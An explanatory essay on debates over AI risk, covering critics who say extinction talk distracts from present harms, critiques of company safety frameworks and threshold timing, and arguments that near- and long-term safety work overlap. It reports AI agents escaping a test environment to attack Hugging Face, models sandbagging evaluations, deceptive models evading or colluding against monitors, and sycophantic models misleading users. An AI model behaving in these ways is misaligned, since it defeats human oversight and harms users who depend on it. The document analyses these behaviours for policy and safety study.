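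Ball adds that dramatic language can shift blame from a company to its product. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The press widely reported that the AI had "gone rogue". Mitchell pointed out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place", and the operators could have turned the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

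### Motive and effect

These accounts contain two different claims. One is that companies warn about the future to escape scrutiny, and the other is that their warnings reduce scrutiny of present harms, whatever the motive. Gebru openly makes the claim about motive. Others' arguments depend only on the second claim. Calo believes most signatories of the 2023 statement were sincere, but still thinks the industry benefits from a public fixation on extinction. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who has said that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

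Sincere beliefs about AI's future may even make companies act less responsibly. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, called OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack negligent. He allows that the company may also have wanted a good test score before a stock market listing. But the more he talks to sources connected to the AI companies, the more he thinks a real commitment to futurist ideas drives their irresponsible behaviour.

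Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, describes an effect that doesn't depend on corporate motives. He finds that because arguments for doom sound like science fiction, many reasonable researchers also dismiss nearer risks, including some that have already arrived, such as machine-learning models that make parole and healthcare decisions. In his account, present harms lose credibility by association with those arguments, rather than losing attention to them.

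The claims about motive and effect need different evidence. Letters, early writings and personal sacrifices are evidence of motive, but proof that an executive wanted to distract people wouldn't show that he succeeded. The evidence of effect is in budgets, laws and news coverage.

Suspicion about motive also applies to people who play down catastrophe. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he said that current problems deserved full attention. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own AI company, calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Their interests don't prove either man wrong, and the same is true of people who warn of catastrophe.

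### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues wrote their analysis because critics had mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where nobody had examined it rigorously. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. His employer therefore has a stake in whether the argument holds, and the paper discloses his affiliation.

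The authors don't attribute the whole argument to any one critic. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim legislation at possible future AI.
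2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether discussion of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Critics complain that executives' warnings about catastrophe are hype that attracts investment. Funding for generative AI did rise almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues see a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted investors and then frightened people. They add that a richer industry could spend more on present problems as well as future ones. The ChatGPT explanation is a good answer to anyone who infers from the timing that the warnings caused the investment. It doesn't rule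 out that warnings brought in some of the money, and Swoboda and colleagues don't measure whether they did. They also point to research on biological misuse that describes no all-powerful machine. That research shows people can discuss the danger without hype, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about executives.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the claim that talk of extinction gives executives more influence over policy by noting that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually did so by minimising risks. This comparison weakens the causal claim, since powerful firms evidently get a hearing without talking about extinction. The list of signatories is weaker evidence because it doesn't show whom ministers consult when drafting a bill. Swoboda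 and colleagues concede that executives who push for self-regulation could distract from current harms, but they blame ordinary commercial incentives.

On companies' public statements, the reply relies on two episodes from 2024 to argue that companies worry about immediate harm to their brands and would rather restrict discussion of every risk than promote one. In the first, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. In the second, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks.

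Two cases aren't enough to establish how an industry talks. The Gemini images embarrassed Google worldwide, so its quick response is weak evidence of how companies handle harms that make no headlines, such as a rejected loan application. The reply therefore mainly shows that evidence is missing. Swoboda and colleagues make a better point about strategy, which is that a company that frightens the public about AI may bring on regulation sooner.

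The strongest reply to the displacement argument is that governments have acted on present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

The deepfake laws and the executive order are counterexamples to any claim that politicians had stopped caring about present harms. The veto is a bigger problem for the paper's argument than the paper acknowledges. Newsom worried about burdening California's AI companies, but he also objected that the bill's focus on large models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. That is close to the critics' complaint, so the veto may show a politician acting on the distraction argument. California has since passed SB 53, and lawmakers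 in New York and Illinois have followed, so the 2024 veto is a poor guide to what legislatures do now.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise, which links the effects to distraction, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They rely on a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. He thought concern about extinction might even increase attention to other risks.

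This evidence refutes the claim that present harms vanished from view, but they might have received even more attention without the warnings about future catastrophe, since searches for everything to do with AI were likely to rise after ChatGPT. Testing this would require comparing what happened with a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without the warnings. Later work on research output, laws and public opinion comes closer to making that comparison.

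The paper grants that there may be "some" distraction. A developer worried about discrimination might remove biased and toxic material from its training data, while one worried about extinction might consider this ineffective. The analysis is weakest on such choices within companies. It gives no figures on how labs divide staff or money between the two kinds of risk, although Calo's argument depends on that division. It also combines four effects into a single premise, when a critic would need only one of them to be true and harmful.

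Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the critics' claims are "largely unsupported". That is fair to the sweeping version of the argument, which says that talk of extinction drives out concern for everything else. A more modest version says that such talk somewhat reduces concern for present harms. Swoboda and colleagues show that critics haven't proved this version, but not that it is false.

### Scott Alexander on the companies' motives

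The warnings grew more urgent in 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Accusations of bad faith also grew. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) sorts these accusations into three supposed plots, in which companies exaggerate the danger to sell their product, to distract from nearer harms, or to win rules that let only a few large firms build AI. He thinks all three are clearly false.

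He first argues that researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried, citing a survey of mostly academic researchers along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Others risked losing money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander then shows that Amodei's fears predate his company. Amodei took part in a long debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he hoped rival developers could be brought to cooperate on safety. Finally, Alexander argues that the plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real, which fits Swoboda and colleagues'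 point that frightening the public invites regulation.

This is convincing evidence that Amodei and many others didn't invent their fears to sell a product. It is weaker evidence of how companies use those fears. In Alexander's own history of OpenAI, for example, Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of AI labs in 2017 to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. According to Alexander, Brockman's business faction usually beat Amodei's safety faction. So a company can employ people whose fears are sincere while its leaders mention those fears when it suits the business.

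Alexander and Gebru also mean different things by regulatory capture. Alexander means strict rules that shut out smaller competitors, while Gebru means companies policing themselves and escaping liability. A single firm could hardly want both at once, so evidence against one plan does not rule out the other.

Alexander's reply doesn't address most of the mechanisms. A sincere warning can still advertise a product, lead lawmakers to regulate models that don't exist, and earn a company goodwill that leads to gentler questions about its current chatbot. He does weaken the claim that companies set the agenda, because many of the people raising the alarm work elsewhere. But Bender's complaint was about whom journalists believe, and a sincere insider can crowd out other experts as easily as a cynical one.

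### What the critics want labs to do

Gebru wants companies to be accountable to outsiders. She said that they would not regulate themselves without external pressure and that society needed "something better than just a profit motive" (Fortune, 2023). Her complaint about liability implies that labs should stop seeking special treatment and accept that existing laws cover their products. She and her colleagues also asked regulators to focus on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies (Rappler, 2023).

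Calo's argument implies that labs should move people and money to work on errors, discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage, and rebuild the teams they cut. Ball wants urgent legislation on fraud, sexual images of children, copyright and political deepfakes. His criticism also implies that a company should describe a security failure as its own, rather than blaming its software or treating it as a force of nature.

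Few of these critics ask labs to ignore the future. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an essay from May 2023, supports the precautionary principle and concrete steps against risks that have not yet appeared. It calls for institutions that can reduce existing risks and handle new ones, and for giving more influence to the groups that have long warned about harm to society. It recommends working on existing systems and their immediate successors, because people can study and control those. A lab could follow this advice and still test whether its next model could help with weapons.

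The same essay asks whether a democratic majority anywhere supports building systems that might endanger humanity. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states its demand in its title. A critic who believes the companies' warnings has little interest in better safeguards at a threshold and asks why a private company should be allowed to approach it at all.

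## The case that safeguards tied to thresholds arrive too late

Other critics believe the warnings about catastrophe but think the companies are preparing too slowly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, granted that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every danger they described. They called this "cold comfort" when progress was so fast and unpredictable, and warned that waiting for more advanced systems before acting might be too late. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published its statement on extinction the same year.

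*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a detailed case against companies' safety frameworks. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, but they speak only for themselves. The paper reviews five companies' frameworks in versions from December 2023 to March 2025, and some of the wording it criticises has since changed. Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect superintelligence to end in disaster, but they think much milder worries are enough to show that the frameworks are weak.

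*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' practices with safety standards from older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper, by 29 authors led from Oxford, lists unsolved problems without proposing solutions. Several of these problems match the critics' complaints, though the paper doesn't campaign against thresholds.

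### What tests can miss

A threshold only works if the company notices that a model has reached it. Collman and colleagues object that a test gives a lower limit on a model's abilities, while companies treat the result as an upper limit. They note that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, revealed abilities that people thought existing models lacked. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

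Companies also handle false alarms differently from missed dangers. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate a worrying result and overrule it if it was a false alarm. According to Collman and colleagues, OpenAI had no way to detect when a dangerous model passed. More testing may not help if a model can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly. Researchers have sometimes found a model behaving in a worrying way and trying to hide it, so tests may be able to reveal a new ability only for a short time.

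A company can also test for the wrong thing. Google DeepMind defines each critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a set always exists. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it has extensive practical knowledge of biology, because it can learn almost any skill, or because it is good at planning and delegating a long project. A company that tests only for biological knowledge would miss the other two capabilities.

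Older industries set limits on the probability of an accident. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent a plane from continuing and landing safely to one per billion flight-hours. AI companies instead set limits on what a model can do, which Ziosi and colleagues regard as a proxy for risk. Such a limit doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is with a model just under it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements to a model. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave this margin out. An alert threshold provides a margin for progress between tests, but it doesn't help if the tests understate what the model can do.

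### When the safeguard does not exist

Collman and colleagues also doubt that companies can produce working safeguards for complex AI agents within months or years. They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release. The frameworks they reviewed predate Anthropic's stronger biological protections of May 2025, so their assessment may be too harsh on newer classifiers.

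Ziosi and colleagues reported in February 2026 that many safeguards were too new for anyone to be confident of their reliability. Filtering the training data seems able to prevent a model from learning about complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

The problem is worse when the danger comes from the model itself. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's only proposed safeguard against a deceptive model was automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Collman and colleagues ask what would do the monitoring, since the model might outwit a weaker AI system or collude with a copy of itself. Google DeepMind had set a second, higher threshold for when monitoring would stop being adequate, but the critics saw no reason to trust the company to recognise when that happened.

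Google DeepMind waits until a model reaches the threshold to choose some safeguards, because it can't always predict what will work. Collman and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a reason to stop before creating a capability that nobody knows how to control. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand them well enough. Collman and colleagues similarly object that a poorly understood danger is not necessarily small.

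A finished safeguard can still come too late if the company applies it only at public release. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know little about how they make that decision. Collman and colleagues extend the concern to training, and fault Anthropic for having standards for deployment and security but none for training. Google DeepMind partly meets this objection in version 3.1 of its framework. If a model reaches a critical level for automating AI research, the company also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, but not for further development.

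### Competition and the decision to stop

If a safeguard isn't ready, the company can stop, but competition discourages this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a race in which companies release unsafe systems even though none of them wants the result. They also point out that when many groups have a dangerous technology, the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everyone. For example, one research team might publish a model with strong biological skills because the model could speed up medical research, even if most other teams think the danger is too great. Google DeepMind similarly acknowledges that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

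Collman and colleagues think competition also distorts how companies describe risk. An honest estimate might frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist, which gives them a reason not to publish one. The critics want each company to state the total risk it is creating, the chance that its tests will miss a dangerous ability, and the level of risk at which it would stop. None of the five frameworks included a process for producing these numbers. The critics admit they can only guess how much of this is deliberate and how much is honest error.

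They also found that the promises to stop were weak. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could each keep their promises without stopping. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said that the company's response to an inadequate safeguard "may involve" pausing deployment or development. OpenAI's 2023 framework restricted work on models at the critical level but exempted "safety-enhancing development", a term that could cover much ordinary training.

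Competition can also hide a gradual increase in danger. Many companies measure *marginal risk*, which is how much risk a release adds compared with a baseline, such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline rises with every release, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing.

### Failures that nobody can correct

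Collman and colleagues point out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many died as a result, but society survived and eventually made cars safer. The critics think society might not get the chance to recover from an AI disaster and make AI safer afterward.

Hendrycks and colleagues use pandemics to show how little time there might be to respond. The omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of being detected and sequenced. Omicron was natural, but an engineered variant could spread just as fast, so a safeguard that a company added three months after an attack could be useless.

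Shah and colleagues also want the safeguard in place before the first disaster. The two sides disagree about whether an alert threshold gives a company enough time to implement it.

### How much warning an alert threshold gives

A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that a dangerous capability can be measured on a scale and doubles at a steady rate, which assumes the gradual progress that Google DeepMind's approach relies on. The time between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is then:

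**lead time = doubling time × log₂(capability threshold ÷ alert threshold)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. If the alert is at a quarter of the capability threshold, the capability has to double twice to reach the threshold, so the company has two doubling times to get ready.

Some of the lead time may pass before the company notices that its model has reached the alert threshold. In the worst case, the model reaches it just after one round of tests, and the company finds out only at the next. The lead time must therefore be at least as long as the gap between tests plus the time needed to build the safeguard. If the company tests every 90 days and takes 180 days to build the safeguard, it needs at least 270 days. The 90-day gap is close to that of Google DeepMind (2024), which aimed to repeat its tests after three months of further training. The 180 days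 is an assumption, since companies rarely disclose how long a safeguard takes to build.

The best-known measurements of the doubling time come from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

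METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

| Trend | Doubling time | Lead time with the alert at a quarter of the capability threshold | Highest alert threshold that gives 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 414 days | 40% of the capability threshold |
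| Since 2023, METR | 131 days | 262 days | 24% |
| Since 2024, METR | 89 days | 178 days | 12% |

The company has 144 days to spare at the slowest rate but is 92 days short at the fastest, even though its tests, alert threshold and engineers are the same in both cases. To get 270 days of warning at that fastest rate, it would have to set the alert at about an eighth of the capability threshold.

Progress may have sped up less in the ten months between the two publications than the drop from 207 to 89 days suggests. The 207-day figure covers six years, while the 89-day figure covers only the most recent models. The choice of tasks also affects the result, since METR got 109 days for the period since 2024 with its old set. Even at 109 days, an alert at a quarter would give 218 days of warning, which is still too late.

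### Why task length is only a stand-in

Nobody has a comparable measurement of how fast models are getting better at helping with a biological weapon. METR's tasks test the skills of programmers and AI researchers, and Kwa and colleagues found signs that time horizons differ by a large factor between fields. Models also do worse on "messier" tasks, where they get little clear feedback or have to find information they weren't given, as in much laboratory work. But performance on these tasks improved at a similar rate, so their messiness is a better reason to doubt the level of a model's ability than the speed of its progress.

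The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. It was four to six times shorter for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time than for tasks it completes 50% of the time. A hacker who can easily try again might accept a model that works half the time, but someone handling a dangerous pathogen might need a more reliable one. Company thresholds, such as "meaningful" help for a novice, usually have no numerical scale, so nobody can say what a quarter of one would be.

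Even where there is a scale, the measurements are imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, so the true figure could be 2.3 times the estimate. With an error that large, a model that appeared to be at a quarter of the threshold would be more than halfway there. At the fastest doubling rate, the company would then have about 72 days before reaching the threshold instead of 178. METR also had human timings for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

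The calculation shows that an alert threshold chosen for one rate of progress can fail at a different rate, but it does not predict when a model will become dangerous.

### The companies' reply

Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its safety buffer. Its 2024 framework also gave it the option of halting deployment or development.

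Testing more often helps least in the example. If the company tested every 30 days, it would need 210 days of warning, but at the fastest rate it would have only 178. Even continuous testing would leave it two days short, because building the safeguard alone takes 180 days. Version 3.1 makes the gap between tests harder for outsiders to work out. It requires a full assessment before a model's first public release, and again for later versions if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The company uses lighter checks to decide whether that has happened.

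Lowering the alert threshold solves the problem in the example if the company does it in time. The company has to notice that progress has sped up before a model passes the old threshold, and it has to accept more false alarms. Nobody else can make it lower the threshold. The GovAI analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* observes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

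The company could also start building before the alert. If it had only 88 days of work left when the tests revealed the problem, it would finish on time even at the fastest rate. So the timing argument is strong against a company that waits for an alert to start building, but much weaker against one that has a tested safeguard ready to switch on. Neither starting early nor setting the alert lower helps if the tests miss a capability altogether.

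Halting training is the most complete answer, because the model then stops approaching the threshold. In the worst case at the fastest rate, the company would have to stop for 92 days, slightly longer than one doubling time. By the time it resumed, a rival that started level and kept going would have a model that could handle tasks about twice as long.

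## The case that present and future risks call for the same work

Some critics say that fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and others say that safeguards will come too late. Both groups want companies to change what they work on. Some researchers think both groups are asking for much of the same work, but these researchers give different reasons. Some argue that present harms make a later catastrophe more likely, so reducing them also helps prepare for the future. Others argue that the same techniques and institutions protect against both. The most modest claim is that people can back the same policies while disagreeing about priorities.

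### Present harms as a cause of later catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can contribute to a catastrophe without becoming any more capable. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that may not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes a disaster more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is a common example, because it might push countries to develop or use more destructive weapons.

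One of their causal paths starts with social media feeds. Companies earn advertising revenue by holding people's attention, so they design recommender systems to maximise measures such as time spent. Posts that provoke anger hold attention well, so the systems promote them. Users become more polarised and therefore spread more misinformation, and people who run disinformation campaigns exploit the division. In a pandemic, governments need the public to trust them enough to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated. If many people refuse, a dangerous virus spreads further, whether it is natural or engineered.

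The early steps are fairly well documented, and conspiracy theories about vaccines circulated widely on social media during COVID-19. The last step, from a badly handled pandemic to one humanity never recovers from, is conjecture. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also leave out most of the ways AI could help people respond to disasters, so they can't show whether today's AI raises the risk overall.

They also don't estimate how much each path adds to the risk. They draw a diagram of the connections and note that tension between states affects five of their six sources of existential risk, while state surveillance affects only one. But they call any ranking based on the diagram speculative. Without estimates, a funder can't tell whether fixing social media feeds would do more to prevent a catastrophe than working directly on dangerous models.

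In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) goes further and argues that present harms could together produce the catastrophe. Most writing on extinction from AI describes a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh describes an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

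Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust their institutions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

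Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives the example of COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would recover. She gives no probability, and she says researchers still need to test the idea with computer simulations.

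Her account still exposes a gap in the companies' reasoning. Shah and colleagues sort harms by whether people can survive and learn from the first case. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society survives each deepfake and each round of layoffs, so a company that observes and mitigates them one at a time might never notice that together they had become dangerous. Most safety frameworks cover the kind of cyberattack that sets off the collapse, but not the years of erosion that made the attack so destructive.

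### Shared techniques and false confidence

Present and future harms can also have the same technical cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. A developer can use the same methods against both, such as filtering that text or scanning the model's answers. Researchers also hope that *interpretability* research, which examines the computations inside a model, will reveal both discrimination and deception that they can't detect from the model's answers alone.

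A model trained to please its users shows how one technique might apply to both present and future risks. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. It might then tell a patient that a serious symptom is harmless, or go along with a suicidal user's plans, which is close to what some families suing chatbot companies allege.

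The future harm that people fear has the same cause. Suppose a company asks a much more capable model to design a safety test, and nobody at the company can fully check the result. Training still rewards whatever the reviewers approve, so the model may learn to produce work that looks right but has hidden flaws. The company might then use that flawed test to decide whether the model is safe to release.

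Researchers who study *scalable oversight* want to help people supervise models that know more than they do. In one method, *debate*, a model defends its answer against challenges from another AI system, often a copy of itself, and a person judges whether the defence succeeded. Researchers can test such methods by *sandwiching*, in which they choose questions where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert. For example, a patient might use a debate to judge a model's medical advice, and a doctor would then check whether the patient was right. A method that passed could help patients now and might help engineers supervise stronger models later.

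However, the test depends on the doctor being able to check the answers. Researchers hope that a method that works under expert supervision will also work where no expert exists, but nobody could confirm that directly. Debate might fail once a model became persuasive enough to win with a false answer, and by then the company would have years of good results as a reason to trust the method.

In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Andrew Critch and David Krueger similarly warned that techniques that work today may give false confidence later. A shared technique could increase the danger if its success on current models persuaded a company to build a stronger model sooner. Companies can retest a method on each new model, but they can use sandwiching only while some expert knows more than the model.

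### What counts as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field's boundaries to reflect these connections. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, privacy violations and economic harm. They find that many researchers and organisations instead treat it as the study of catastrophes that future systems might cause.

In their view, this narrower definition makes the field less effective. Funders pass over projects on present harms without asking how much harm those projects could prevent, and officials leave the relevant experts out of political discussions. The field also loses people who understand how AI affects society and might have useful ideas about catastrophes too.

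Under the narrower definition, experiments on existing models, which are much easier to study than hypothetical ones, also count as safety research only if the researchers argue that the lessons will carry over to future systems. Oddly, two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that made this argument would belong to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and they have a point about who gets funding and status. But a company that plans to rely on a technique for a stronger model does need to know whether the results carry over, which is the question ARCHES raises.

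Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that if safety means only preventing distant catastrophes, a company can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as *safety-washing*. This resembles the distraction argument, but they present it as a risk and don't give an example of a company doing it. A company could also abuse a broad definition by pointing to its hate-speech filters when asked about biological weapons.

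One worry is that catastrophic risks would lose priority in a broader field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on those risks would have to compete on how much harm it prevents, and they suspect that it would not come out ahead. Their answer assumes that the broader field could make this comparison and choose projects purely on merit, but any field that could do that would do well. A definition of the field doesn't help a real funder weigh measurable bias in a hiring tool against a guess about a pandemic that may never happen.

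Their practical advice doesn't depend on settling the comparison. They say AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social and catastrophic harms should be presented at the same conferences. Researchers who study deception by AI could then learn from those who study misinformation.

### Agreement without shared priorities

Other researchers have tried to reduce the hostility between the two camps. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) suggested that the camps would achieve more by persuading AI researchers to care about the effects of their work than by arguing over which effects matter most. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as entirely disconnected.

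Part of the disagreement comes from the labels "near-term" and "long-term." Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people use them to describe four different things, namely how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. These don't always go together. For example, an algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations, and researchers may neglect that possibility if they think only in terms of current problems and superintelligence.

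The labels also make people more likely to misread their opponents. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether people could do anything useful about the risk today and how important it was to try.

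In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose a way to cooperate despite that disagreement, which clearer language won't remove. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their reasons. They credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The approach suits urgent problems where nobody expects to resolve the underlying dispute in time.

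Stix and Maas give disinformation as one example. The same law could serve people who want to protect public debate from it now and people who want society to still be able to make informed decisions when it faces a greater danger. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperating on military AI, on limits to surveillance and manipulation, and on norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

Stix and Maas support the proposal with historical examples. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for a 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to influence policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the different outcomes, and Stix and Maas say only that division "may have contributed"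 to the nanotechnologists' failure.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down as AI changes and can be too vague to guide anyone. An agreement on outside audits could easily be too vague. Gebru wants AI companies to answer to outsiders, and critics of safety frameworks complain that companies judge their own risks, so both might support a law requiring audits. They would then have to decide whether the auditor should look for discrimination or test whether a model can help build a weapon.

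### Work that helps only one side

Stix and Maas accept that some policy projects matter to only one of the two groups. The same is true of some technical work. Protecting a model's weights from theft may help prevent a catastrophe, but it does not help a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. An auditor could help that applicant by comparing how often the tool rejects equally qualified men and women, but that comparison would not show whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

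| Work | Use against present harms | Use against a future catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Research on scalable oversight | Could reduce flattering or misleading answers | Could help people supervise models that know more than they do |
| Interpretability research | May reveal discrimination | May reveal deception |
| Classifiers | Block hate speech, if trained to recognise it | Block help with weapons, if trained to recognise it |
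| Protecting model weights | Little | Stops thieves from removing a dangerous model's refusals |
| Auditing a hiring tool for bias | Finds unfair rejections | Little |
| Testing whether a model helps novices make pathogens | Little | Shows whether the model needs stronger safeguards |

Developers can use the same method to build classifiers for many harms, but a classifier trained on examples of hate speech won't recognise a request for help growing a virus. Companies therefore save the most effort at the research stage and less when they build and run a particular safeguard.

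The institutions differ too, even in Kasirzadeh's account. For decisive risks, she recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI similar to that used for nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that watch separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole financial system. She would combine the two, but governments would have to pay for both.

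Some work falls outside even the broad definition of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that proposals for holding companies accountable are mainly about justice for people AI has already harmed, which is a different aim from preventing harm. Gebru's complaint that companies want to escape liability is partly about that kind of justice, so a merged ethics and safety team could prevent a great deal of harm without resolving her complaint.

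The two aims can also conflict. A company that wants to keep weapon builders from using its model may check customers' identities and monitor their conversations more closely. This gives it more information about its other customers, and surveillance is one of the present harms that Kasirzadeh fears will accumulate.

When staff and money are limited, specialised work should sometimes come before shared work. Suppose a month of shared research would prevent two units of present harm and two of expected future harm, while a month on a specialised safeguard would prevent five units of one kind and none of the other. Someone who cares equally about both should choose the specialised safeguard, because it prevents five units instead of four.

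Shared work reduces the conflict over resources, but a company still has to divide the rest of its budget between tasks that help different people. It can move money between these tasks more easily than staff, since an expert in network security can't readily take over a discrimination audit. Much of the choice is therefore about whom the company hires.

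## Does work on future risks take attention and money from present harms?

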